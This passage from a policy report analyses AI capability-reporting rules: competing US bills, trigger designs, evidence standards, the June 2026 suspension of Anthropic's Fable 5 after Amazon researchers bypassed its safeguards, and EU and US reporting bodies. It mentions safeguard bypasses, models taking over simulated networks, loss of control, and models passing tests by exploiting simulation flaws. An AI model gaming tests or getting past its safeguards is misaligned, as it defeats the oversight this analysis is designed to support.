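The bill also requires developers to report near misses, in which a listed incident or harm was "reasonably likely to occur" and would have posed a serious risk, but only circumstances unrelated to the developer's safeguards prevented it. One example in the bill is "the absence of capability or intent on the part of a user".

Suppose a security hobbyist gets past a model's filters and obtains a working method for shutting down a hospital's network. She deletes it and tells the company. Her good intentions, not the safeguards, prevented harm, and the next person to get past the filters the same way might be a criminal. Under the clause, her good intentions count as luck. This is sensible because the developer didn't choose her and doesn't know how many of its other users would act as she did.

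The capability clauses keep misuse likelihood out of the rule, but the phrase "reasonably likely to occur" in the near-miss clause brings it back in. If the hobbyist never meant any harm, it's hard to say that harm was likely, so the developer has to imagine some other user in her place and guess what that person would have done. A better test would be whether the safeguards would have stopped a user who wanted to cause the harm. The developer could check that by repeating the hobbyist's requests.

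The word "only" is another weak point. If a filter blocked two of her ten requests, the company could claim that its safeguards had played a part and it therefore had nothing to report.

### Protections and penalties

A company may hesitate to describe a dangerous model to a government that could sue it. The bill therefore keeps a report, and anything the company created solely to prepare it, out of civil, criminal and administrative proceedings against that company. Federal, state and local governments may not use the information to regulate the company or bring an enforcement action against it.

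There are three exceptions. Agencies may use the information to respond to, reduce or prevent a risk. They may also use it to enforce the reporting duty. And the developer remains liable for its actions if someone can prove them with independently obtained evidence. For example, California could not use OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack in its lawsuit, but it could still demand the original logs, because they existed before the report.

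The ban on regulating and the exception for preventing a risk could easily conflict. If an agency with the necessary powers told the developer to delay its model until hospitals had installed a security update, it would be preventing a risk by regulating. Under the exception, nothing in the restrictions may limit such preventive use, so the agency would probably win. But the developer would have an argument, and the time lawyers took to settle it might matter. The bill should specify which rule prevails.

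The maximum penalty is $2 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation is a separate offence. A report 30 days late could therefore cost a company $60 million, or 0.6% of annual revenue if it brings in $10 billion. Before imposing a fine, the department must hold a hearing if the company wants one, and consider how serious the violation was and whether the company tried in good faith to comply. The department could also issue subpoenas and inspect records. That power matters at least as much as the fine, because an official who sees only what the developer chose to file cannot tell what is missing.

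The US House of Representatives referred the bill to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. By late August it had gained two Democratic cosponsors but had not received a vote, according to PolicyRisk's US House of Representatives record. Rep. Moran's office quotes support from two advocacy groups, the Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network, in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, as Lau and colleagues report, so any successor bill will need their votes.

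### Bills with stricter triggers

In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been circulating its own draft federal bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would have to report major safety incidents. But the duty closest to a capability notification would fall on outside evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each company and its models. An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to report it within 72 hours of completing the assessment, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

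According to CNA, the draft would let a judge halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of a disaster that killed or badly hurt over 50 people, or cost more than $1 billion. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. If evaluators have to apply the same test before they report, the simulated network attack would rarely qualify. An evaluator can see that the model took over the network, but to call the danger to a hospital imminent, they would also need to know that somebody was about to attack one, which the developer's files are unlikely to show.

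The draft has two advantages. An outside evaluator has less reason than the developer to play down a finding, and a strict trigger makes sense if the next step is to ask a judge to stop a company from using its model. But officials also need information well before they have grounds for such a step. The 72 hours begin only when the evaluator completes an assessment, which might take months, so they are less impressive than they look. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI also thought it was weaker, although CNA quotes him as calling it "pretty reasonable".

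The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two separate routes for reporting. All frontier developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control both count even if nobody is hurt, whereas California's SB 53 requires death or injury in both cases. A successful test on a simulated network still wouldn't count as an incident.

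The other route is reporting by licensed evaluators. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. An evaluator would have to file an extra report within seven days of deciding that new information, "emergent model capabilities" or changes to a model had made its earlier findings wrong. If the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the evaluator would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

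This apparent capability trigger requires a full risk assessment, because the evaluator has to decide whether the company's safeguards are still "acceptable". The bill defines acceptable safeguards as those good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. Two evaluators could read the same test logs and disagree about whether a report was due, because one thought attacks on hospitals were rare and the other didn't.

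The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Its reporting terms may change. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, outlined a revision on 19 November that would expand independent verification. The full text had still not come out ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast.

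An older proposal asked for test results more directly. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) announced a draft rule that would have required developers of the most powerful models to tell the Commerce Department about their development work, cybersecurity and red-teaming results. Red-teaming here meant testing for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or making it easier for non-experts to develop weapons. The duty to report depended on the model's size, not on what the tests found, so developers would have reported good and bad results alike. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, and the rule never took effect.

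The four texts would catch quite different findings:

| Finding | AI Incident Reporting Act | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act | 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model takes over a simulated company network | Probably, within 7 days | Only if an evaluator finds an imminent risk | Not as an incident; perhaps through an evaluator | Yes, with the other test results |
| A laboratory trial can't tell whether a model helps novices make a virus | Arguable | Very unlikely | Perhaps through an evaluator | Yes, if it was part of red-teaming |
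| A hobbyist gets past the filters and deletes the attack plan | Arguable, as a near miss | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| A model automates AI research at an engineer's request | Probably not, because the engineer prompted it | Very unlikely | Perhaps through an evaluator | Unclear |
| An intruder copies a model's weights and does nothing with them | Yes, within 7 days | Unclear, since it depends how the draft defines an incident | Yes, within 72 hours | Unclear |

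### Kinds of trigger

Lawmakers can start a reporting duty with computing power, a test score, a named capability, an observable event, or the developer's own judgement.

Computing power is the easiest criterion to verify, but it can't show which dangers a model presents. If training becomes more efficient, the threshold would need to be lowered, yet the FRONTIER Act would let officials only raise it. Computing power is best used to decide which developers must test their models, and a different criterion should determine what they report.

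A test score is a much better guide to danger, as long as the rule fixes how the developer runs the test. Suppose a developer must report a model that completes a simulated attack at least once, and that the model's true success rate is 10%. The developer has a 27% chance of seeing a success in three attempts, 65% in ten, and over 99% in 50. A developer that preferred not to report could stop early. Test scores also go out of date, because officials learn very little from a pass once every new model passes.

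A rule based on a *named capability*, such as the ability to take over a company network without a human operator, stays useful longer than one based on a single test because developers can show the capability in several ways. But somebody has to decide whether a particular result amounts to the capability, for example whether success against an undefended network counts. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the developer decides, subject to the department's guidelines.

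A rule can name a capability, list the tests that demonstrate it, and set a reporting deadline that runs from the day a model passes one. Passing a test is an event with a date and a log, so it is easy to recognise. Officials already collect reports of other events, and the White House's task force has put a senior defence official in charge of designing a way for companies to flag "breaches, hacks, and other incidents", as Hoefer puts it. Most of these events come too late to serve as early warning, but a test result can provide it.

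The remaining option is to rely on the developer's own judgement by requiring it to report anything it believes could cause severe harm. Supporters of this approach can point out that no list will include every danger, and that staff often notice a new ability before a regulator has thought of it. If the rule contained only a list, a company could discover a severe danger that wasn't on it and legally say nothing.

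The main argument for objective triggers is that they are easier to enforce when a company would rather not report. An official can prove that a model passed a test but would struggle to prove what managers believed about it. A catch-all rule would also favour evasive companies over honest ones, and if it punished mistakes of judgement, companies' lawyers might report everything to avoid penalties.

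Objective triggers are the better basis for fines, but they should not be the whole rule. A legislature could fine companies for failing to report a listed result and add a catch-all that punished only deliberate concealment, such as an internal memo calling a capability catastrophic and advising staff not to tell the government. This would cover unlisted capabilities without punishing honest misjudgements. The AI Incident Reporting Act's catch-all instead lets the Secretary add capabilities to the list by regulation. Companies would get clear notice of each addition, but writing a regulation can take a year, and AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubled in less than six months.

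### What "cannot rule out" means

A developer may be unsure whether its model has a capability, apart from any question of misuse, and lawmakers need a rule for that case too. They could require a report only when the developer has shown that the capability exists, when it reasonably believes so, or whenever it *cannot rule out* the capability. The last standard reverses the burden of proof, because the developer must report unless it has good evidence that the model lacks the capability.

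Companies already use a "cannot rule out" standard for their own decisions. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against helping people make weapons, although it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. It had ruled out that need for earlier models but could not do so for Opus 4. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra had. A law requiring notice when a company cannot rule out a capability would have given officials 25 more days to prepare than a law requiring notice only after the company confirms it.

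Neither company needed to know how many people would misuse the model. "Cannot rule out" is a standard for evidence about what the model can do, so lawmakers can apply it without an estimate of how likely misuse is.

If "rule out" is taken literally, though, nobody can ever rule anything out. If a model fails all ten attempts at a simulated attack, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). Ruling out a rate of 10% takes 29 failures in a row, and ruling out 5% takes 59. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models could not rule out that they more than doubled novices' success on a typical task, so a literal rule might have covered every model in it. To be useful, the standard needs a numerical threshold, such as "cannot rule out a success rate of one in ten".

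Requiring developers to report any dangerous capability they can't rule out gives them a better incentive to test than requiring them to report only what they know, which gives them a reason not to look. If a model is safe, its developer can avoid filing by testing it thoroughly. But a developer could also comply by sending the same notice for every model and testing none of them properly. A rule can discourage this by making developers state which further tests would settle whether the model has the capability and when they will run them.

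An unnecessary report takes little more than staff time, so lawmakers can also require less evidence for a report than a company would want before restricting a product.

### A drafter's choices, in order

A central body should first write a list of reportable capabilities. Each entry should name a capability and at least one test that demonstrates it. For the hospital example, the capability might be "takes over a company network without a human operator, once someone has given it initial access", and the test might be a standard simulation.

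For the *severity floor*, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both use the same figures as SB 53. An attack that closed one hospital for a week might kill fewer than 50 people, so a lower floor, such as the loss of an essential service, would suit an early-warning system better. To keep likelihood out of the rule, the drafter should ask how bad the harm would be if the misuse succeeded. The central body can apply the floor once, when it writes the list. If every developer applied it to every finding, some would decide that their own model was only slightly dangerous.

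Under the *standard of evidence*, a passed test should always be enough to require a report. If the model fails, the developer should still have to report unless it can rule out a success rate of one in ten.

The *elicitation level*, or how hard testers try to draw out a capability, has to be high enough for the test to show what the model can do. The rule should set a minimum computing budget and a standard set of tools, and require testers to switch off the safety filters. Testers should also have to read the logs of successful attempts, since models sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in the simulation. A fixed budget will become too small as computing gets cheaper, so the central body would need to raise it every year. If a developer uses a larger budget for its own purposes and the model passes, that result should count too.

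The seven-day reporting period should start as soon as the test result exists. If it started when managers finished discussing the result, they could delay the report by prolonging the discussion. Seven days is probably short enough, because it is about 5% of AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months. The rule also needs a deadline for running the tests, such as before ordinary staff start using the model. Otherwise, a company could put off reporting by testing late.

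The *contents* are the fields of a hazard inventory, from the version tested to who can use the model. The developer should have all of this information in its records, so "to the extent known" should apply only to other matters, such as suspected attackers. The form can include an optional box for misuse likelihood, which a developer can leave blank and still comply.

Developers should send an update when the facts an official would act on have changed. For example, a new version might pass another listed test, the developer might decide to open the model to the public, or the original result might turn out to be a mistake. An increase from six successes to seven would not require an update.

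Drafters are most likely to forget to provide a way to remove capabilities from the list. Once anyone can download a model with a listed capability, a report that a twentieth model has it adds very little, even though the danger remains. The AI Incident Reporting Act lets the Secretary add capabilities, but only Congress could remove those named in the statute. Entries could instead expire after two years unless the central body renewed them. The body could then replace an outdated entry with a more demanding capability, such as taking over a network that has active defenders.

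Put together, the core of the rule is short:

> A developer must notify the authority within seven days after a covered model passes a listed test, or after the developer completes the required attempts and cannot rule out a success rate of one in ten. The notice need not include an estimate of how likely misuse is.

### Three invented findings

A company tests a new model on the listed network simulation with its filters off. The model succeeds in four of ten attempts, and the logs show no shortcuts. Only 30 employees can use it, and the company has no plans to release it. This is the *clear* case, and the company has seven days to report. The report should say how few people can use the model, but the company must still file it. The AI Incident Reporting Act would probably require a report as well.

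Another company runs a listed test on the control system of a simulated water plant. Its model fails all ten attempts because it gets stuck each time in the office network that leads to the plant. This is the *borderline* case. Ten failures can't rule out a success rate of one in ten, so the company must either report or make at least 19 more attempts. But more attempts of the same kind would prove little, because the model would presumably get stuck in the same place. The company should instead start the model inside the control system and test it there. If the model succeeds, the company must report it. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, by contrast, the company could plausibly stop testing after ten failures and say it had no reason to believe the model had the capability.

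A third company finds that its model writes fake invoices that fool 40% of volunteers. Criminals could make a lot of money with this skill, but the company doesn't have to report it, because no single fraud would shut down an essential service and fake invoices are not on the list. However, an intruder could use the same skill to trick a hospital employee into giving them initial access to the network, a step that the listed simulation leaves out. If the model had also passed that simulation, the company would have to report the pass, and an official would want to know about the invoices too. Under a list that treats each capability separately, the company wouldn't have to report the invoices unless the drafter added a field for other abilities that would help with the same attack.

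## What can authorities do with such reports, and what can go wrong?

The first of these three companies now reports its four successes in ten attempts and leaves the misuse likelihood box blank. An official must decide how to respond to a danger to hospitals without knowing whether anyone plans to attack one.

### From report to decision

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes a process for this situation. A single *coordinator* inside the US government would receive evidence of dangerous capabilities and pass noteworthy reports to *defenders*, the agencies that can analyse the danger further and respond. In the hospital example, the process might work as follows.

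The coordinator first checks the result by reading the logs and having someone repeat the test. If ten new attempts produced only one success, that would not show that the company had exaggerated, because even with a true success rate of 25%, two sets of ten attempts would differ by at least as much as these two results about 19% of the time.

Repeating a test takes staff, computing power and access to an unreleased model. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues note in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that the federal AI testing body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had a $10 million budget in 2024. IAPS wants Congress to fund CAISI so that other agencies can run tests themselves or audit the companies' tests.

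The coordinator then compares the report with those from other developers. If three rival models with the same ability are already publicly available, delaying this one would do little to protect hospitals, but warning the hospitals would be more urgent. The comparison only works if the developers ran the same test with similar amounts of computing power.

Next, the coordinator asks police and intelligence agencies which people or groups might want the capability. The federal department that ran the lapsed chemical security program was similarly supposed to judge threats that companies could not see. The answer can be useful without being a probability. For example, the agencies might report that a criminal group had attacked three hospitals this year and was looking for people who could run AI agents.

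The coordinator can then warn the people who run hospitals' computer networks that an intruder with one stolen password may soon be able to take over a whole network in hours, and advise them to limit what each account can reach. The warning would not have to name the model or explain the attack.

Finally, the authority decides whether to do more. It could ask for another test, ask the company to limit which customers get access at first, or use whatever legal power it has to delay the release. A test result with no estimate of how likely misuse is can justify a warning but rarely a ban.

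### Who should get which information

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose that developers give details of training, upcoming training runs and planned uses only to government. Developers would share test results, incidents, evidence of dangerous capabilities and descriptions of safeguards with government, independent experts and other developers. A developer would receive other developers' information only if it contributed its own.

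Government agencies that receive reports would need to be able to keep the information secure, understand it and act on it impartially. Kolt and colleagues suggest that reports about cyber capabilities might go to cybersecurity agencies and reports about biological capabilities to biosecurity agencies. They also suggest that developers might tell only some agencies about the most dangerous capabilities.

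Under the proposal, rival developers in the hospital example would learn of the network attack, but the hospitals and software makers that would have to close the gaps would not. Rivals could use the news to protect their own models, but they could also decide to copy the ability. IAPS's scheme fits the example better because it also includes private organisations that can defend against the capability.

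The US government has since adopted parts of these ideas, mostly for software flaws. The executive order of 2 June directed the Treasury and other agencies to form a clearinghouse that finds vulnerabilities, confirms them and helps distribute patches (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). If the model in the example found a flaw in hospital software, the clearinghouse could help get it fixed. But it has no stated role in receiving reports that a model can take over networks.

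The order also created a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers that volunteer such a model can work with the government to choose trusted partners, similar to IAPS's defenders, for early access. But the process covers only cyber abilities, and Congress has not passed a law creating a coordinator for capability reports.

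### The cost of ranking without likelihood

Officials who rank hazards without knowing their likelihood will waste some effort. Software security offers a good measure of how much. Security teams have long used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10. Its basic score reflects how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much damage could follow, but not how likely anyone is to try. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will be seen exploiting the flaw within the next 30 days.

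Researchers compare such systems by coverage and efficiency. *Coverage* is the share of exploited flaws that a team would have fixed by following the scores. *Efficiency* is the share of the fixed flaws that attackers actually exploited. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, calculated both for the cut-off that best balanced them in each system:

| System | Coverage | Efficiency |
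|---|---|---|
| EPSS, third version | 67.8% | 78.5% |
| EPSS, second version | About 45% | About 45% |
| CVSS | 32.3% | 6.5% |

Many teams use a lower CVSS cut-off and fix every flaw rated 7 or above. FIRST, the association that maintains CVSS and EPSS, tested this rule on about 139,000 flaws, using exploitation data from October 2023. Teams following the rule would have fixed 57% of all flaws, including 82% of the exploited ones, but only 4% of the flaws they fixed would have been exploited ones. If they had instead fixed every flaw with an EPSS probability of at least 10%, they would have fixed only 2.7% of all flaws, including 63% of the exploited ones, and 65% of the flaws they fixed would have been exploited ones.

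FIRST replaced the third version of EPSS in March 2025, so current figures will differ. The comparison still shows that likelihood estimates are very valuable when hazards far outnumber the people available to deal with them. But the wasteful rule missed fewer exploited flaws, 18% rather than 37%, so an authority that feared a single catastrophic miss might reasonably accept the extra work.

Nobody can build an equivalent of EPSS for AI capabilities yet. EPSS was trained on thousands of exploited flaws, each with a public identifier, and network sensors around the world can often recognise attempts to exploit them. Attacks planned with AI have no similar identifier to show which model or capability was used. Developers can see some misuse in their own logs, but they have no logs for models that people download and run themselves. The attacks that matter most are also too rare to train a prediction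 system on.

Investigators could start collecting the missing data after each serious attack by recording whether the attackers used AI, which model they used and what it did for them. This would take years to produce useful predictions.

### More reports than anyone can read

In February 2024, the US standards institute NIST sharply cut back its analysis of new software flaws in the National Vulnerability Database, which supplies many security teams with CVSS severity scores. Companies and researchers kept reporting flaws, but NIST no longer processed most of them, and by late May more than 10,000 were waiting for analysis.

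An AI authority could end up in the same position. Gailmard and colleagues warn that broad or ambiguous reporting duties can discourage participation or overwhelm a system with poor reports. They recommend mandatory reports for a narrow class of severe events and voluntary reports for the rest. Their proposal concerns harm after a model's release, but the reasoning applies equally to dangerous capabilities.

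A short list of tests would keep the number of reports low enough for a small team to read them all. If ten developers each tested six versions of their models a year for five listed capabilities, they would send at most 300 reports, even if every version had every capability. Likelihood would then matter much less for ranking the reports than it does for ranking 139,000 software flaws. If developers instead had to report anything that "could enable serious harm", nobody could predict how many reports they would send.

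The lapsed chemical security program is some evidence that a central body can sort many reports by hazard, but its forms contained chemical names and weights, which are easier to sort than test results. IAPS suggests that agencies and developers agree on a common language for reporting and ranking capabilities. This would help with sorting test results, although nobody has tried it on a large scale.

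### A reason not to look

Kolt and colleagues point out that a duty to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. California's requirement to submit summaries of internal-use assessments gives developers a similar reason to assess less thoroughly. The older rules for new chemicals had this problem, because the government asked for test results without requiring tests.

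Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical and hand over any test data it had, but it did not normally have to test the chemical. In 2005, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported the EPA's estimate that only about 15% of these notices included health or safety test data. This shows that officials can't rely on companies to test voluntarily. It doesn't prove that the duty to disclose deterred testing, since companies may have skipped tests simply to save money.

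The best remedy is compulsory testing, combined with the "cannot rule out" standard. Drug regulation provides strong evidence that companies will run tests if the law requires them. Drug companies run expensive trials because they can't sell a new drug without them. A reporting law would not make developers wait for approval, so it would have to rely on fining those that skip tests.

Kolt and colleagues also suggest protecting developers from liability for what they report. Aviation offers evidence that such protection encourages reporting. Since 1976, NASA has collected about two million confidential reports of safety problems from pilots and other aviation workers, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report within ten days. But developers, unlike pilots in a near collision, can avoid discovering a danger by not running a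 test. Legal protection would therefore encourage them to report what they find, but it wouldn't be enough to make them run the tests.

### The June 2026 directive

An authority can also overreact to a hazard. The best-known example began with another company's report of a way around a model's safeguards, not with a capability notification from the developer.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against cyber misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release of Fable and that the government had not objected.

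On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called officials about a report by its researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Axios reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

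According to an Anthropic source, the government told the company at 1 p.m. on 12 June to withdraw both models within 90 minutes because of an unspecified national security threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a copy of a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's central demand that Anthropic get a licence before providing the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

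Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the bypass was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It described the vulnerabilities it had seen as minor and already known. According to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), White House adviser David Sacks replied that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. Another official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks (*Scoop*, 2026).

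Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. All the models it tested (at least eight, including its small Haiku 4.5) could write the same exploit demonstration. If this is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in finding this, but Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, reached a similar view after Anthropic showed her Amazon's report. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

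On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, after evaluating "diversion risks" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June it withdrew the remaining controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

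Much of the government's reasoning is still not public. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considered export control law a plausible legal basis, but the government had not confirmed that this was the basis it used. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. That evaluation is not public. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler also confirmed that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and said no such review was required.

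Nolan cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. Semafor did not know what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with the company. If officials had good evidence, they were responding to a known threat, not overreacting to the mere possibility of misuse.

On the public evidence, the order looks like an overreaction. To avoid it, officials mainly needed to compare Fable 5's answers with those of other models, which they could have done in a day. That comparison would have helped more than an estimate of how likely misuse was. Their best argument for the order is that the model behind Fable 5 was unusually capable, so a small gap in its safeguards might have led to a larger one. That would more easily justify urgent talks, and perhaps a short, limited pause, than an order that cut off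 every user. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, adds that safeguards nobody can bypass are currently unattainable. No frontier model could stay on the market if any bypass were grounds for withdrawal.

Advance notice did not prevent the crisis either, because the government had no established process for acting on what Anthropic told it. Rozenshtein wants Congress to create one with clear standards, and Anthropic has also called for a process set out in law. Such a law could require the authority to compare a finding with what other models can do, explain in writing why a milder measure would be inadequate, and review the decision within days. Courts and agencies have long experience with legal duties to explain decisions, but none with applying them to AI models.

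Anthropic has also drafted a 0-to-4 severity scale for bypasses with its industry partners. It combines four scores: how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs, and how easily someone could find it. If the first score is zero, the whole rating is zero. For example, a technique that got a model to find the severe Log4Shell flaw would have rated highly in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, but would rate zero today because every scanner can detect it.

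Rating the bypass on this scale would have focused the June dispute on the right question without requiring anyone to count potential attackers. But a developer rating a bypass of its own model has an incentive to conclude that attackers gain little from it, so an authority would have to check the scores. The scale is still a draft, and there is no evidence yet that different assessors would give the same finding the same rating.

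The order may also affect what companies tell the government. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, quoted by Nolan, warned that it could discourage AI companies from being open with officials. Kessler suggested the opposite when he told the committee that companies now know his bureau can restrict models if they don't use the voluntary process. Anthropic did promise more information afterwards, including prompt notice of significant bypasses, but one company's behaviour under heavy pressure is weak evidence for either view. Legal limits on using a company's reports against it would reduce the fear of reporting, but they would need to let officials act in a real emergency.

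### When a report helps an attacker

A report about a hazard can help people who want to cause harm. The worst-case scenarios that US chemical companies file under the Risk Management Program show how far a release could spread and how many people it could reach. In the late 1990s, the Environmental Protection Agency planned to put these scenarios on the internet. The FBI and other security agencies objected that terrorists could search them for the deadliest targets. Environmental groups argued that residents had a right to know and that publicity would push companies to make their sites safer.

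Congress responded in August 1999 with the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act, which kept the scenarios offline while officials studied the problem. Under rules issued the following year, the public can read paper copies in federal reading rooms. Each person can look up ten sites a month and take notes but can't make copies. Officials can use the scenarios for emergency planning.

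This compromise lets residents learn about the plant near their home while making it hard for anyone to rank thousands of plants by how many people they could kill. Nobody can tell whether it has prevented an attack. It also makes people less likely to use the information, because they have to make an appointment and travel to see it. An authority could do something similar with AI by warning hospitals about a type of attack while keeping the model's name and full test results confidential.

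Keeping reports secret from the public does not stop the government that receives them from using what it learns. Since September 2021, companies that sell network products in China have had to report newly discovered flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours, so the ministry can learn of a flaw before anyone has fixed it. The rule also restricts sharing unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

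Microsoft's 2022 *Digital Defense Report* linked the rule to greater use of previously unknown flaws by hackers based in China. In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council report, Cary and Del Rosso traced how reported flaws could reach organisations that work with China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service. The rule's official purpose is to get flaws fixed, and it requires companies to fix them. The evidence that reported flaws are used in attacks is circumstantial, since neither report connects a particular filing to a particular attack. But the concern is reasonable, because an intelligence service with early access to unfixed flaws has a strong incentive to use them.

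A capability report is usually less useful to an attacker than a report of a software flaw. An intruder who reads that a model took over a simulated network in four of ten attempts still needs the model and a real network to attack. The report becomes dangerous if it includes prompts that bypass safeguards, unfixed flaws that the model found, or instructions for making a virus. The simplest remedy is to omit these details from the standard form and let officials inspect them at the company when they need to. Officials would take longer to check a result, but they couldn't leak or misuse details they hadn't received.

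Even if a report omits these details, an intelligence agency could keep the capability secret and use it against foreign networks instead of warning hospitals. In the United States, the NSA both protects government systems and spies on foreign ones, and its director decides which models the June executive order covers. The order calls for conditions on how the government uses the models developers share, but it does not itself prohibit offensive use.

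A law could instead send reports to a civilian coordinator and require it to warn defenders by a fixed deadline, unless a named official gave written reasons for delay. The aviation reporting system offers some support for separating these roles, since pilots report to NASA, which cannot penalise them. But no aviation agency wants to exploit a near collision, so the system's success is weak evidence that a civilian coordinator could resist pressure from an intelligence service.

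## How is responsibility for AI reports divided between central and local bodies?

Acting on a report of a dangerous capability takes several bodies. The European Commission and US federal departments are *central bodies*, with authority over a whole territory. EU member states, US states, counties and cities are *local bodies*. A US federal coordinator can warn a hospital about a dangerous capability, but it can't license the hospital, inspect its network or send ambulances when the network fails. States, counties and cities mostly do those jobs. The table shows what each body did in December 2026.

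| Task | EU | US federal government | US states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the list | EU lawmakers set the conditions for models, and the Commission can adjust thresholds | No statute; the NSA's director picks models for a voluntary cyber process | Legislatures define incidents; developers set their own capability thresholds |
| Receive reports | AI Office, plus national authorities for some incidents | A White House task force has demanded incident reports, with unclear legal force | California's Office of Emergency Services; New York's new office from January 2027; Illinois's emergency agency, mostly from 2028 |
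| Add threat intelligence | Member states' police and intelligence services | Intelligence agencies and the FBI | State police, with little access to classified files |
| Warn defenders | National cyber response teams | CISA | State cybersecurity centres |
| Plan for emergencies | Member states, regions and municipalities | Federal emergency agency, mainly in support | State, county and city emergency services |
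| Enforce | Commission for general-purpose models; national authorities for most AI systems | No capability duty to enforce | Attorneys general |
| Publish | Commission's list of models with systemic risk | No duty | Yearly summaries in California and New York |

In the United States, states receive the legally required reports, but the federal government has nearly all the intelligence needed to interpret them.

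### How the EU separates models from systems

EU law distinguishes a general-purpose *model*, which can do many tasks, from an *AI system*, a product that people use. Only the Commission, through its AI Office, can enforce the rules for general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most AI systems. If a French company used an American model to build a tool for sorting emergency patients, the AI Office would deal with the model's ability to attack networks, and a French authority would deal with whether the tool put patients in the wrong order.

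The boundary is harder to draw when one company makes both the model and the product, as with most well-known chatbots. The original AI Act already let the AI Office supervise these products. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, strengthened the office's role in supervising them and AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some uses, such as policing and border control. The package also delayed most rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028. Centralizing supervision saves the developer from explaining the same test results to 27 authorities, but fewer officials see those results.

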